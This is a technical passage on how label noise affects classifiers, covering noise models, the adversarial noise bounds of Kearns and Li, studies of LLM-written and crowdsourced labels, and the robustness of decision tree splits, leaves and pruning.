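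Massart noise also makes computation harder. Diochnos describes a breakthrough by Diakonikolas and colleagues, an efficient method for learning linear classifiers under Massart noise for any distribution of examples. It guarantees an error of at most η_b + ε, measured against the noisy labels. Under symmetric noise at rate η_b, this is nearly optimal, because even the true rule disagrees with a share η_b of the labels. Under Massart noise, the guarantee can be weak. If the labels of a few patients are wrong 40% of the time and the overall noise rate is 5%, the true rule disagrees with 5% of the labels, but the method only guarantees an error of at most about 40%.

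In many labelling tasks, experts do little better than chance on some cases, which violates the Massart bound. Tsybakov noise allows error rates arbitrarily close to one half as long as such cases are rare. For some constants A and α, the share of examples with an error rate of at least 1/2 − t must be at most A·t^(α/(1 − α)). For example, with A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of examples can have an error rate of 40% or more, and at most 1% can have one of 49% or more.

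### When an adversary can rewrite whole records

Under malicious noise, an adversary gets control of each record with probability η and may replace both the features and the label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε for every distribution of examples if

η ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

Diochnos's version of the proof needs only two kinds of patient. A common kind makes up a share 1 − ε of the population, and a rare kind makes up the remaining ε. There are two candidate rules, one of which is correct. They agree about the common kind, but one classifies the rare kind as ill and the other classifies it as well. A learner that gets the rare kind wrong has an error of at least ε, so to do better it must find out which rule is correct.

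The adversary uses every opportunity in the same way, by inserting a rare patient with the wrong label. The learner then sees three kinds of record:

| Record | Probability |
|---|---|
| Common kind, right label | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| Rare kind, right label | (1 − η)ε |
| Rare kind, wrong label | η |

The last two probabilities are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). At that rate, rare patients are labelled ill and well equally often, and the data look the same whichever rule is true. A learner that is usually right when the first rule is true is therefore usually wrong when the second is true. A higher noise rate is no easier for the learner, because the adversary can leave the surplus records unchanged.

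To guarantee an error of at most 5%, a learner needs the rate of malicious noise to be below 4.76%. At that rate, an adversary controls about 100 of 2,100 records. The 2,000 honest records cover 1,900 common patients and 100 rare patients, all correctly labeled. If the adversary adds 100 rare patients with the wrong label, the learner sees both labels equally often for rare patients and can't tell which is right. When the rate of malicious noise is 10%, no learner can guarantee an error below 11%, and at 20% none can guarantee an error below 25%.

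Symmetric noise at 4.76% would leave more than 95% of the rare patients with the right label, and a modest sample would be enough to identify that label. The adversary has an advantage because it controls the features, so it can direct all of its errors at one small group.

Without that control the limit disappears. Diochnos shows that when the adversary can change only the labels of randomly selected records, minimising disagreements works at any noise rate below one half and needs no more data than under symmetric noise. The adversary does the most damage by flipping every label it can, which produces symmetric noise. Each label it leaves unflipped either has no effect on the comparison between the true rule and a bad one or shifts it by two disagreements in favour of the true rule.

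### Labels written by a language model

Errors that always confuse the same classes can do more harm than symmetric ones at the same noise rate. Suppose a helpdesk sorts messages into twelve topics, and 40% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are symmetric, 60% of login questions keep their correct label and each of the other eleven topics gets 3.6% of them. If all the mislabeled login questions are labeled "password" instead, the correct label leads by only 60% to 40%, and a small sample can easily reverse that lead.

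Label errors do more harm when messages are ambiguous. Suppose that 70% of messages with a certain wording are about logins and 30% are about passwords, and that mislabeled login questions are labeled as password questions, while mislabeled password questions are assigned to a third topic. At an error rate of 40%, the login label goes to 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of these messages and the password label to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%. The password label is now the most common even though most of the messages are about logins, and more data will not change that.

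Khan and Misri measured the difference in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (10 November 2026). They trained Laya, a neural network with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and a question and picks one of several named answers. The tasks included sorting support requests by topic, routing messages to departments and rating urgency. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. The same model then answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the examples where its answer matched the intended one. For comparison, they trained a much simpler classifier on the same data, a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and character sequences (TF-IDF).

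They then corrupted the training labels and left the test labels alone. Symmetric noise replaced an answer with a random different one. Confusable-pair noise always replaced a given answer with the same wrong one, chosen because models trained on clean labels gave it a higher probability than any other wrong answer. The table shows test accuracy, with the change from clean training in brackets, in percentage points calculated before rounding.

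| Training labels | Laya | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5% (−3.4) | 79.1% (−6.9) |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% (−8.7) | 66.4% (−19.5) |
| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4% (−7.4) | 75.8% (−10.1) |
| 40% confusable-pair | not run | about 51% (−35.1) |

At 20%, confusable-pair noise lowered Laya's accuracy more than twice as much as symmetric noise did. For TF-IDF, the drop from confusable-pair noise was about one and a half times the drop from symmetric noise at 20%, and nearly twice at 40%. Khan and Misri ran out of time to test Laya with confusable-pair noise at 40%.

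They also converted the losses into an equivalent amount of clean data. Training on all 2,818 examples with 20% symmetric noise was like training on about 1,100 clean ones, or about 455 when the noise was 20% confusable-pair. These figures are rough because they come from a fitted curve and a single training run for each kind of noise. Losses were larger on smaller data sets, as the theory of symmetric noise predicts. With half the training data, Laya lost 5.6 points to 20% symmetric noise instead of 3.4.

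The comparison probably overstates the gap a little. The researchers chose the partners by looking at mistakes on the test examples, which could make confusable-pair noise more harmful on those examples. They also didn't test fixed partners chosen at random, so the results can't show whether the harm comes from the similarity of the two labels or from each label always being replaced by the same wrong one.

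To see which pattern is closer to real errors, Khan and Misri had a different language model label the test set. It disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of the examples. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions (48%), it chose the confusable partner, which the researchers calculated without using the example in question. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched the partner about 27% of the time, so the model seems to favour confusable pairs, though 33 cases are too few to say how strongly. By interpolation, Laya would lose about 0.1 points at an error rate of 3.5% if the errors were symmetric and 1.3 points if they were all between confusable pairs.

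### Human errors in image data

Human annotators' mistakes also depend on the individual example, which neither kind of noise in that study reproduces. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected such mistakes for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. Three paid online workers labelled each of the 50,000 training images, and all three agreed on the label for 60% of them.

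The researchers made several sets of labels from the answers. Using one worker's answer per image gives a noise rate of 17% to 18%, and taking a majority vote lowers it to 9%. A deliberately worse set uses a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one, which raises the rate to 40%. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 40% of the labels were wrong with one worker per image.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors depended only on the class by using a neural network to sort each class's images into five groups by similarity. Class-conditional noise would produce about the same errors in every group, but the human errors differed between groups far more than chance could explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

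They then generated synthetic class-conditional noise with the same transition matrix as the human errors, so that both sets of labels confused the same classes at the same rates. The two sets differed only in which images were mislabeled. The table shows the accuracy of a standard neural network, ResNet-34, on clean test images.

| Label set | Noise rate | Human errors | Synthetic errors, same matrix |
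|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 92.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst answer | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0% | 76.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With one worker labeling each image, human errors lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.9 points, and synthetic errors lowered it by 1.9. The theory suggests that the synthetic errors did less damage because CIFAR-10 classes overlap little, which limits the harm from class-conditional errors as long as most labels in each class are right. Human errors are concentrated in groups of similar images, where the wrong label can be the most common one. This is more likely in the worst-answer set, because an image that each worker mislabels 21% of the time has an even chance of ending up with a wrong label there.

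A correction that assumes class-conditional noise therefore recovers little of the lost accuracy. One such method, which adjusts training with an estimated transition matrix, raised accuracy on the worst-answer set from 77.7% to 79.8%. Some other methods nearly closed the accuracy gap between human and synthetic errors, so the gap is partly due to ordinary training.

On CIFAR-100 the gap was only about one point. Its human labels violate the theory's conditions even at the level of whole classes. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common human label was wrong, so a learner would not learn the official class however much of this data it had. Some of the recorded errors are also debatable. For photographs of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

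### Errors from web searches

*Beyond Synthetic Noise*, an earlier study by Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), seems to point the other way, as it found that real errors did less harm than synthetic ones. The researchers searched the web for images of each class in two data sets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of everyday objects and animals) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car). Three to five people checked whether each image matched its search term. The researchers then replaced between 5% and 80% of the correct training images with web images that did not match. For comparison, they made versions of the data sets with symmetric label flips at the same levels. The table shows a neural network's accuracy at the end of training on these images alone.

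| Noise level | Mini-ImageNet, flips | Mini-ImageNet, web errors | Cars, flips | Cars, web errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.8% | 68.5% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 58.0% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| 40% | 43.5% | 54.7% | 37.2% | 76.9% |
| 80% | 14.0% | 39.8% | 1.3% | 43.0% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones. Another likely reason is that many of the wrong images belong to none of the classes. A search for ladybugs returns flies, for example, and a network that learns to label flies as ladybugs loses no accuracy on a test without flies. A symmetric flip, however, gives a picture of one tested class the label of another. The errors in CIFAR-10 also stay within the tested classes. Wei and colleagues compared them with synthetic errors between the same pairs of classes, while Jiang and colleagues compared web errors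 with flips to any class, so the two results are compatible.

However, the web errors were harder to correct. On Mini-ImageNet with 50% noise, a method the researchers designed for noisy labels raised the network's best accuracy during training by 16.3 points with flipped labels but only 2.4 points with web errors.

### What later work found

Both image studies used networks from before 2022, but more recent work also finds that the pattern of errors matters. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced label errors by degrading CIFAR-10 images with blur, fog or graininess and having four classifiers label them. Each training image got the label given by one of the four, picked at random. They compared these labels with those in an existing benchmark, where imperfect classifiers label undamaged images.

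When networks trained on the original, sharp images, the source of the errors made little difference at noise rates up to about 20%, but a large difference at about 48%. Ordinary training reached 63% accuracy on the older benchmark and 59% to 61% on the new labels at similar noise rates. Co-Teaching, a method that tries to ignore wrong labels, reached 66% on the older benchmark but only 43% to 45% on the new labels.

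The new errors were concentrated in a few classes. With grainy images, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. Co-Teaching assumes that wrong labels are harder for a network to fit than right ones, which may no longer hold when so many of the wrong labels are the same. The new labels matched human disagreement about CIFAR-10 images more closely than the older benchmark did, especially when the damage was mild. The severe cases in which Co-Teaching failed were less realistic, and a different set of classifiers might have concentrated the errors in other classes.

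The pattern of label errors makes little difference for some questions. *LARP* (2025) studied how much accuracy is lost when one filter has to clean a data set for several learning algorithms. Its results were similar with the human labels for CIFAR-10, at a noise rate of 17%, and with uniform synthetic noise.

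## Why splits and leaves in decision trees can survive label noise

The guarantees for symmetric label noise described so far apply to learners that compare whole rules and keep the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Decision tree programs instead choose one question at a time and never revise an earlier choice. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016) proved in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* that many of these programs still grow the same tree from symmetrically noisy labels as from clean ones, as long as every part of the tree has plenty of examples.

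### How a tree grows

A tree starts with all the training examples in one group, the root node. The program tries every candidate split, such as "saturation below 95%" or "temperature above 38.5 °C", and scores each by how well it separates the classes. The best split divides the node into two child nodes, and the program repeats the process on each child. A node that the program stops splitting is a leaf. The tree gives each new patient the most common class among the training examples in the leaf the patient reaches.

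The score depends on impurity, which measures how mixed the classes in a node are. If a share p of the examples belongs to one class and q = 1 − p to the other, the common measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Pure node | Evenly mixed node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini impurity | 2pq | 0 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | −p log₂ p − q log₂ q | 0 | 1 |
| Misclassification rate | min(p, q) | 0 | 0.5 |

CART, one of the standard tree programs, uses Gini impurity, and C4.5 uses entropy. The gain of a split is the impurity it removes, where a is the share of examples that go left:

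gain = G(parent) − a × G(left) − (1 − a) × G(right)

Suppose half of the 1,000 patients in a node have pneumonia. A split on saturation produces two groups of 500, in which 80% and 20% have pneumonia. Gini impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a gain of 0.18. A split on temperature produces groups with pneumonia rates of 70% and 30%, a gain of only 0.08, so the program splits on saturation.

### Why Gini gains keep their order

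Wrong labels don't change which patients go left or right, because a split looks only at features. They change the recorded share of each class. Under symmetric noise, a share p becomes (1 − 2η)p + η in a large sample, and the Gini impurity becomes

2[(1 − 2η)p + η][(1 − 2η)q + η] = (1 − 2η)² × 2pq + 2η(1 − η)

The last term is the same for the parent and both children. Since the children's weights add up to 1, it cancels out of the gain, which leaves

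noisy gain = (1 − 2η)² × clean gain

At a noise rate of η = 0.2, the gains are multiplied by 0.36, so saturation's gain falls from 0.18 to 0.065 and temperature's from 0.08 to 0.029. At η = 0.4, the multiplier is 0.04 and the gains are 0.007 and 0.003. Saturation has the larger gain at both noise rates, so the tree still splits on it.

With two classes, the Gini gain of a split equals 2a(1 − a)(p_L − p_R)², where p_L and p_R are the shares of one class on the two sides. Noise multiplies the difference p_L − p_R by 1 − 2η, so it multiplies every gain by (1 − 2η)² and keeps the gains in the same order. The same argument works for c classes, with 1 − ηc/(c − 1) in place of 1 − 2η. Because the factor is squared, two-class gains keep their order even when η is above one half, although the leaves would then predict the wrong class.

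Ghosh and colleagues prove similar results for two other criteria. Noise multiplies the gain in misclassification rate by 1 − 2η when η is below one half. With two classes, the twoing rule, an alternative from the inventors of CART, equals half the Gini gain, so it ranks splits in the same order.

For the trees to match, the program must also stop splitting in the same places. It does if it stops at a fixed depth, at a minimum number of examples, or when no split has a positive gain. If it requires a fixed minimum gain, it can stop earlier on noisy labels. With a minimum of 0.05, for example, it would accept the temperature split on clean labels but reject it at η = 0.2.

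### How noise can change the best split under entropy

Entropy gains do not all shrink by the same factor, and Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which noise changes the winner. In a node where 30% of the examples are positive, split 1 divides the examples into halves with 10% and 50% positives. Split 2 puts 30% of the examples on one side, where only 1% are positive, and the rest on the other, where 42% are. They compare clean labels with η = 0.4, but the order has already changed at 10% noise:

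| Noise rate η | Entropy gain, split 1 | Entropy gain, split 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.169 |
| 0.1 | 0.0848 | 0.0841 |
| 0.2 | 0.0447 | 0.0421 |
| 0.4 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |

Entropy rates splits with nearly pure groups more highly than Gini does, but label noise makes those groups look mixed. At η = 0.4, the side with 1% positives appears to have 40.2%. Split 1 ranks higher under Gini even on clean data, with a gain of 0.080 against 0.072 for the other split. When the proportion of positives is near one half, the entropy curve has almost the same shape as the Gini curve, so under heavy noise an entropy-based program tends to choose the split that ranks highest under Gini on clean data.

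This probably matters little in practice. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that their example is unusual, because in many simulations the best split by entropy was the same with and without noise. Wilton and Ye (2023), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, grew some trees with Gini and others with entropy on two-class versions of six data sets. The average accuracies of the two kinds of tree stayed within three percentage points of each other at every noise rate from 0% to 40%.

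### The vote at a leaf

Even with the right splits, a small leaf can predict the wrong class, because the wrong labels may outnumber the right ones by chance. A large leaf won't, because symmetric noise multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2η and so can't reverse it.

Take a leaf with five patients who all have pneumonia. The vote goes wrong if at least three of the five labels are wrong, which has probability

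10η³(1 − η)² + 5η⁴(1 − η) + η⁵

This is 5.8% at η = 0.2 and 31.7% at η = 0.4. The table gives the chance of a wrong vote in pure leaves of different sizes.

| Examples in the leaf | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 17 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 19.9% |

These percentages translate directly into lost accuracy. If every leaf were pure and had five examples, a tree with perfect splits would misdiagnose about 6% of new patients at η = 0.2.

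Ghosh and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to find a leaf size that keeps the chance of a wrong vote below δ:

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ρ²(1 − 2η)²)

Here ρ is the majority's lead with clean labels, which is 1 in a pure leaf. For 95% confidence, the bound requires 17 examples in a pure leaf at η = 0.2 and 150 at η = 0.4. The bound is conservative, and the exact numbers are 7 and about 65. Mixed leaves need far more examples. If 70% of the patients in a leaf have pneumonia, ρ is 0.4 and the bound rises to 105 at η = 0.2 and 937 at η = 0.4. A wrong vote in that leaf also lowers accuracy less than in a pure leaf, because the other class is right for 30% of the patients.

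The calculation assumes that the program chose the leaf without looking at these labels. Real programs choose splits that make the recorded labels in each leaf agree, so they also favour leaves that group wrong labels together.

### Experiments with large leaves

Ghosh and colleagues tested Gini trees and random forests that each combined the votes of 100 randomised trees. They randomly flipped between 0% and 40% of the labels and measured average accuracy on a clean test set over ten runs.

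Their four artificial data sets have two features and up to 40,000 examples. In two of them the classes form a checkerboard, and in the other two they occupy separate rectangles. With at least 250 examples in every leaf, trees and forests both stayed about 99% accurate or better at 40% noise on three of the sets. On the finer, 16-square checkerboard, trees fell from 99.8% to 95.2% and forests from 99.9% to 96.2%.

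The real data sets are much smaller, and there the minimum leaf size was 50.

| Data set | Examples | Tree, 0% | Tree, 20% | Tree, 40% | Forest, 0% | Forest, 20% | Forest, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 683 | 92.4% | 90.5% | 83.7% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 91.9% |
| German | 1,000 | 72.1% | 72.0% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| Splice | 3,175 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 73.6% | 94.6% | 93.0% | 81.9% |
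| Spam | 4,601 | 89.0% | 87.4% | 79.6% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 88.7% |
| Wine | 4,898 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 66.6% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| Magic | about 19,000 | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 82.7% |

At 20% noise, no tree lost more than two points of accuracy. At 40%, the losses ranged from 6 points on Magic, the largest set, to 18 on Splice. A minimum of 50 examples per leaf is too small for that much noise, since even a leaf whose 50 examples all truly belong to one class predicts the wrong class about 8% of the time at η = 0.4. The forest's steady 69% accuracy on German is little evidence of noise tolerance, because 70% of the examples belong to one class and always predicting that class would score about the same.

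Ghosh and colleagues also varied the amount of data for the simpler, four-square checkerboard. To reach 95% accuracy, a tree needed about 400 training examples at 20% noise and about 4,000 at 40%. This is close to the ninefold increase, (0.6/0.2)², that the formula for leaf size predicts. Even trees trained on 20,000 examples lost accuracy to noise if their leaves could be tiny, while a minimum of 50 examples per leaf was enough to withstand noise of up to 30%.

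### Small nodes and near-tied splits

In a node with few examples, even a worthless split shows a positive gain, because chance makes its two sides differ a little. *Distributional Split Criteria for Random Forests* (2026) derives the average size of this chance gain. For Gini, it equals the node's impurity divided by the number of examples, or 0.005 in an evenly mixed node of 100 patients. But if the records contain 50 worthless features that are unrelated to each other, the largest of their gains will typically be about 0.03.

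On clean labels, saturation and temperature have gains of 0.18 and 0.08, well above the largest gain a worthless feature gets by chance. At η = 0.2, temperature's gain of 0.029 is no better than that chance gain, and at η = 0.4, saturation's gain of 0.007 is far below it. Noise shrinks the real gains but not the chance gains. Additional candidates make the problem worse. In *Partition Tree* (2026), a tree method that picks the largest gain gradually got worse at predicting concrete strength as the researchers added correlated copies of a feature, which is consistent with noisy gains outranking real ones.

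Ghosh and colleagues also bound the number of examples needed to rank two useful splits correctly. The bound grows as 1/(ρ²(1 − 2η)²), where ρ is now the difference between the two clean gains. Its constants are very loose. For ranking the saturation split against the temperature split at η = 0.2, the bound gives about 110,000 patients, while a rough normal approximation suggests that a few hundred would be enough if the two splits are unrelated.

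Choosing the second best of two nearly equal splits need not lower accuracy much. On the simpler checkerboard, every first split has zero gain in a large sample, because each side contains equal shares of both classes. The proof's assumption of a single best split therefore fails, and the first split depends on chance variation in the sample. The trees still reached 99% accuracy at 40% label noise, because almost any first split makes the next ones informative.

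Label noise does change the predictions for individual people. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, estimated each person's class probability in three credit data sets, drew 200 new sets of labels from those probabilities, and grew a tree on each. Changes in tree structure accounted for 7 to 15 times as much of the variance in predicted probabilities as chance variation within fixed leaves did. On one of the data sets, structural changes typically moved a person's predicted probability by about 10 percentage points. These labels vary because the outcomes are uncertain, but random recording errors should disturb the choice of splits in a similar way. *REALITrees* (2026) cites earlier evidence that more noise increases the number of nearly optimal trees and the disagreement among their predictions.

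Searching more thoroughly for the best tree does not remove the problem, and may fit the errors more closely. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) compares CART with a method that searches for the best tree as a whole and allows slanted cuts. On artificial data, the methods lost similar amounts of test accuracy up to 20% label noise. Between 20% and 25%, CART lost another 1.5% or 1.7%, depending on how the researchers limited the tree's size, while the new method lost 0.9%. But at noise levels of 5% and above, the new method's trees fitted the noisy training labels better than the true tree did.

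### Noise that is not symmetric

Ghosh and colleagues' proof covers only symmetric noise, but with two classes the Gini result also holds for class-conditional noise. If labels are wrong at rate η₊ for patients with pneumonia and η₋ for patients without it, the difference between the two sides of a split in the proportion labeled as pneumonia is multiplied by 1 − η₊ − η₋. Every Gini gain is therefore multiplied by the square of that factor, so the best split doesn't change.

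Label noise causes errors at the leaves rather than the splits. With η₊ = 0.4 and η₋ = 0.2, a leaf where 70% of patients have pneumonia has only 48% labelled with it and so predicts "no pneumonia", which is the threshold shift described earlier. Pure leaves still predict the correct class, and Ghosh and colleagues' trees scored between 97% and 99.9% with these error rates on the artificial data, where the classes do not overlap.

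If the error rates are known, correcting the leaves is simple. For the leaf above, (0.48 − 0.2)/0.4 gives back the true 70%. *Exploring Loss Design Techniques for Decision Tree Robustness to Label Noise* (Sztukiewicz, Good and Dubrawski, 2024) proves that forward correction, a standard technique for neural networks, amounts to exactly this when applied to a tree. It changes the values in the leaves but not the splits. The correction brought no benefit on six data sets, but it was tested only under symmetric noise, where the majority in a large leaf is already right, so it may still help when error rates differ between classes.

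Instance-dependent noise can distort even the choice of splits. Suppose 20% of the patients in each of two equally large wards have pneumonia, and one ward's records are all correct while the other's are wrong 40% of the time. In the second ward, 44% of patients will appear to have pneumonia, so splitting by ward will have a Gini gain of 0.029 although the true rates are the same.

Label noise also makes it harder to choose the size of the tree. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that the most accurate classifier on noisy data is always the most accurate on clean data only if the noise is symmetric. They grew trees of increasing depth on a data set with 42% pairwise noise. The depth with the highest accuracy on held-out noisy labels had a clean accuracy 18% below that of the best depth.

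An adversary can do far more damage with far fewer errors. In *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) let an adversary see the sample and then replace a share η of the examples, including their features. They assume that every mixed node has some split whose correlation with the class is at least γ. Trees grown with Gini or entropy can then still reach an error of ε if η is below roughly εγ. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.5% of the examples, up to a constant factor. This tolerance is weaker than in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, because the tree may differ from the one grown on clean data and may have to be enormous.

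Blanc and colleagues also show that the limit can't be much higher. In their construction, the true class depends on a few relevant features, each of which makes the positive class more likely. The adversary inserts examples in which all of these features point to the wrong class, using just enough to cancel each feature's correlation with the class. Each relevant feature then has a gain of exactly zero, so the program can keep splitting on irrelevant ones until the tree is enormous.

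### Split criteria designed for noisy labels

Several researchers have tried to make trees more robust by changing how they score splits. The 2019 paper *Improving Robustness of Random Forest Under Label Noise* added a noise-tolerant loss function to random forest training. Wilton and Ye studied single trees more systematically, using the fact that every impurity measure corresponds to a loss function. Choosing splits by Gini is the same as greedily minimising squared error, and entropy corresponds to cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. The losses they call conservative, which include counting errors, all give the misclassification rate as the impurity measure.

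A tree that chooses splits by misclassification rate stops growing early. Suppose 80% of a node's examples are positive, and a split produces equal halves with 95% and 65% positives. The Gini gain is 0.045, but the misclassification rate doesn't improve because both halves still have a positive majority. Wilton and Ye prove that a program using this criterion stops exactly when no available split would change the majority class on either side. This prevents many useless splits when labels are noisy, but on clean data it can also block a split that would have made later ones useful.

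They tested the criteria on trees of unlimited depth with a minimum leaf size of one example. The table shows accuracy on clean test data for three two-class problems. The last row for each problem uses a criterion they designed, min(p, q, λ√(pq)), which equals the misclassification rate at λ = 1 and behaves more like Gini as λ shrinks. They chose λ by testing on a held-out fifth of the noisy training data.

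| Data set | Criterion | 0% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Gini | 100.0% | 77.9% | 59.1% |
| | Misclassification | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| | Adjustable | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Covertype | Gini | 95.1% | 75.4% | 58.0% |
| | Misclassification | 77.2% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| | Adjustable | 94.9% | 85.9% | 76.4% |
| MNIST, odd or even digit | Gini | 94.1% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
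| | Misclassification | 88.1% | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| | Adjustable | 94.0% | 87.9% | 82.0% |

On Covertype, label noise barely changes the accuracy of trees split by misclassification rate, but with clean labels they are 18 points less accurate than trees split by Gini. The adjustable criterion closes most of that gap and was among the best at nearly every noise level. Sztukiewicz and colleagues describe the same early stopping as a defect. They prove that symmetric losses make each leaf predict a single class with certainty, so every candidate split may have zero gain, especially when one class is much larger than the other. They conclude that such losses are unsuitable for growing trees, but Wilton and Ye's results suggest that their suitability depends on how noisy the labels are.

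The Gini trees in this table did much worse than those of Ghosh and colleagues, which lost at most two points at 20% noise on the real data sets. The likely reason is leaf size. A tree whose leaves each hold one example should be right about 80% of the time at η = 0.2 and 60% at η = 0.4, even if it would be perfect when trained on clean labels. The Gini trees on Mushrooms came close, with 78% and 59%. Wilton and Ye did not test Gini trees with larger leaves, so their experiments can't show how much a new criterion would help beyond setting a minimum leaf size.

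## Oversized trees, small leaves, pruning and filtering

A decision tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure reproduces all its training labels, including the wrong ones. It makes extra splits to separate each mislabeled patient from the correctly labeled patients around it, and new patients who land in the resulting leaf get the wrong prediction. Larger leaves prevent this, but they can combine small groups of patients who really are different with the patients around them. Every remedy for oversized trees has to trade one of these mistakes against the other.

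### One wrong label, four extra nodes

In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) illustrates the problem with 14 Saturday mornings, described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind and labelled as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. A tree with eight nodes, counting the leaves, classifies them all correctly. It tests the outlook first. Overcast mornings are always suitable, sunny ones are suitable if the humidity is normal, and rainy ones are suitable if there is no wind.

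Quinlan then relabels one overcast morning, which was hot, humid and windless, as "unsuitable". No single question separates it from the other three overcast mornings, and the smallest tree that fits all 14 labels now has 12 nodes. One such tree adds questions about humidity and wind below "overcast", so it classifies every future morning that is overcast, humid and windless as unsuitable.

A program that always picks the split with the largest gain does even worse. The wrong label cuts outlook's entropy gain from 0.246 to 0.060 and raises humidity's from 0.151 to 0.258. The program therefore splits on humidity first, and the finished tree has at least 15 nodes.

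### Stopping before the tree fits the noise

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum gain for each split. Quinlan found that a threshold high enough to keep out irrelevant features also kept out relevant ones, which made the trees worse on clean data. He got better results with a chi-square test, which checks whether a split separates the classes more than chance would.

Suppose a node has p positive and n negative examples, and a split sends pᵢ positives and nᵢ negatives down branch i. If the feature had nothing to do with the class, the branch would contain on average

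p′ᵢ = p × (pᵢ + nᵢ)/(p + n)

positives, and n′ᵢ follows in the same way. The test adds up the deviations from these values:

χ² = Σ [(pᵢ − p′ᵢ)²/p′ᵢ + (nᵢ − n′ᵢ)²/n′ᵢ]

The program considers a split only if its χ² exceeds the 99th percentile expected by chance, which is 6.6 for a two-way split and 9.2 for a three-way one. If no feature passes, the node becomes a leaf and predicts its majority class.

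For the four overcast mornings, one of them mislabelled, a split on humidity scores only 1.3 on the test, so the program keeps the leaf and the wrong label does no harm there. But on the clean data, the correct first split, on outlook, scores only 3.5. The test would reject that split too, leaving a tree that classifies every morning as suitable. Fourteen examples are too few for such a strict standard, and Quinlan warns that the test is unreliable when the expected counts are very small.

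Quinlan reports that the test prevented overgrown trees without affecting performance on noise-free data, but that can't be true of every data set. On the checkerboard that Ghosh and colleagues used, no first split has any gain in a large sample, so a program with this test would usually stop at the root and classify half the cases correctly.

### Growing the whole tree and then pruning it

C4.5, Quinlan's later program, grows the tree first and prunes it afterwards, so a useless-looking split can survive if the splits below it prove useful. Frank (2000), in *Pruning Decision Trees and Lists*, describes the procedure. Starting from the bottom of the tree, C4.5 compares each subtree with a single leaf that would replace it. It can't simply count training errors, because the subtree nearly always makes fewer. Instead it gives each leaf a pessimistic error rate, the upper end of a confidence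 interval, with a default setting of 25%. For a pure leaf with N examples this rate is

1 − 0.25^(1/N)

or 75% for one example, 50% for two and 13% for ten. The program multiplies each leaf's rate by its number of examples and adds up the results. If the single leaf's total is no higher than the subtree's, it replaces the subtree.

In the 12-node tree, the overcast branch ends in three leaves, two with one example each and one with two examples. Their predicted errors add up to 0.75 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5. A single leaf with all four examples misclassifies one of them, and its pessimistic error rate of about 54% gives 2.2 predicted errors. This is fewer than 2.5, so C4.5 replaces the branch with a leaf. By the same comparison, C4.5 keeps the questions for sunny and rainy mornings, so replacing the overcast branch is enough to restore the original tree. C4.5 can also replace a subtree with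 its branch that has the most examples.

The statistical basis of this rule is weak, as Quinlan acknowledged, because the error estimates come from the same examples used to grow the tree. Frank concludes that the rule tends to prune too little. He cites experiments by Oates and Jensen in which trees grown from a random part of the data were much smaller than trees grown from all of it, and only slightly less accurate. They blame the bottom-up order of pruning, because by the time the program evaluates a large subtree, it has already pruned the lower branches to reduce estimated error on the same data.

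Pruning can also lower accuracy on data with no added noise. Weiss and Hirsh (2000), in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, ran C4.5 on 30 unaltered data sets. Pruning lowered the average error from 18.4% to 17.5%, and the error on hepatitis records from 22.1% to 18.2%. But it raised the error from 0.3% to 0.6% on a chess endgame and from 25.5% to 27.7% on a data set called Coding.

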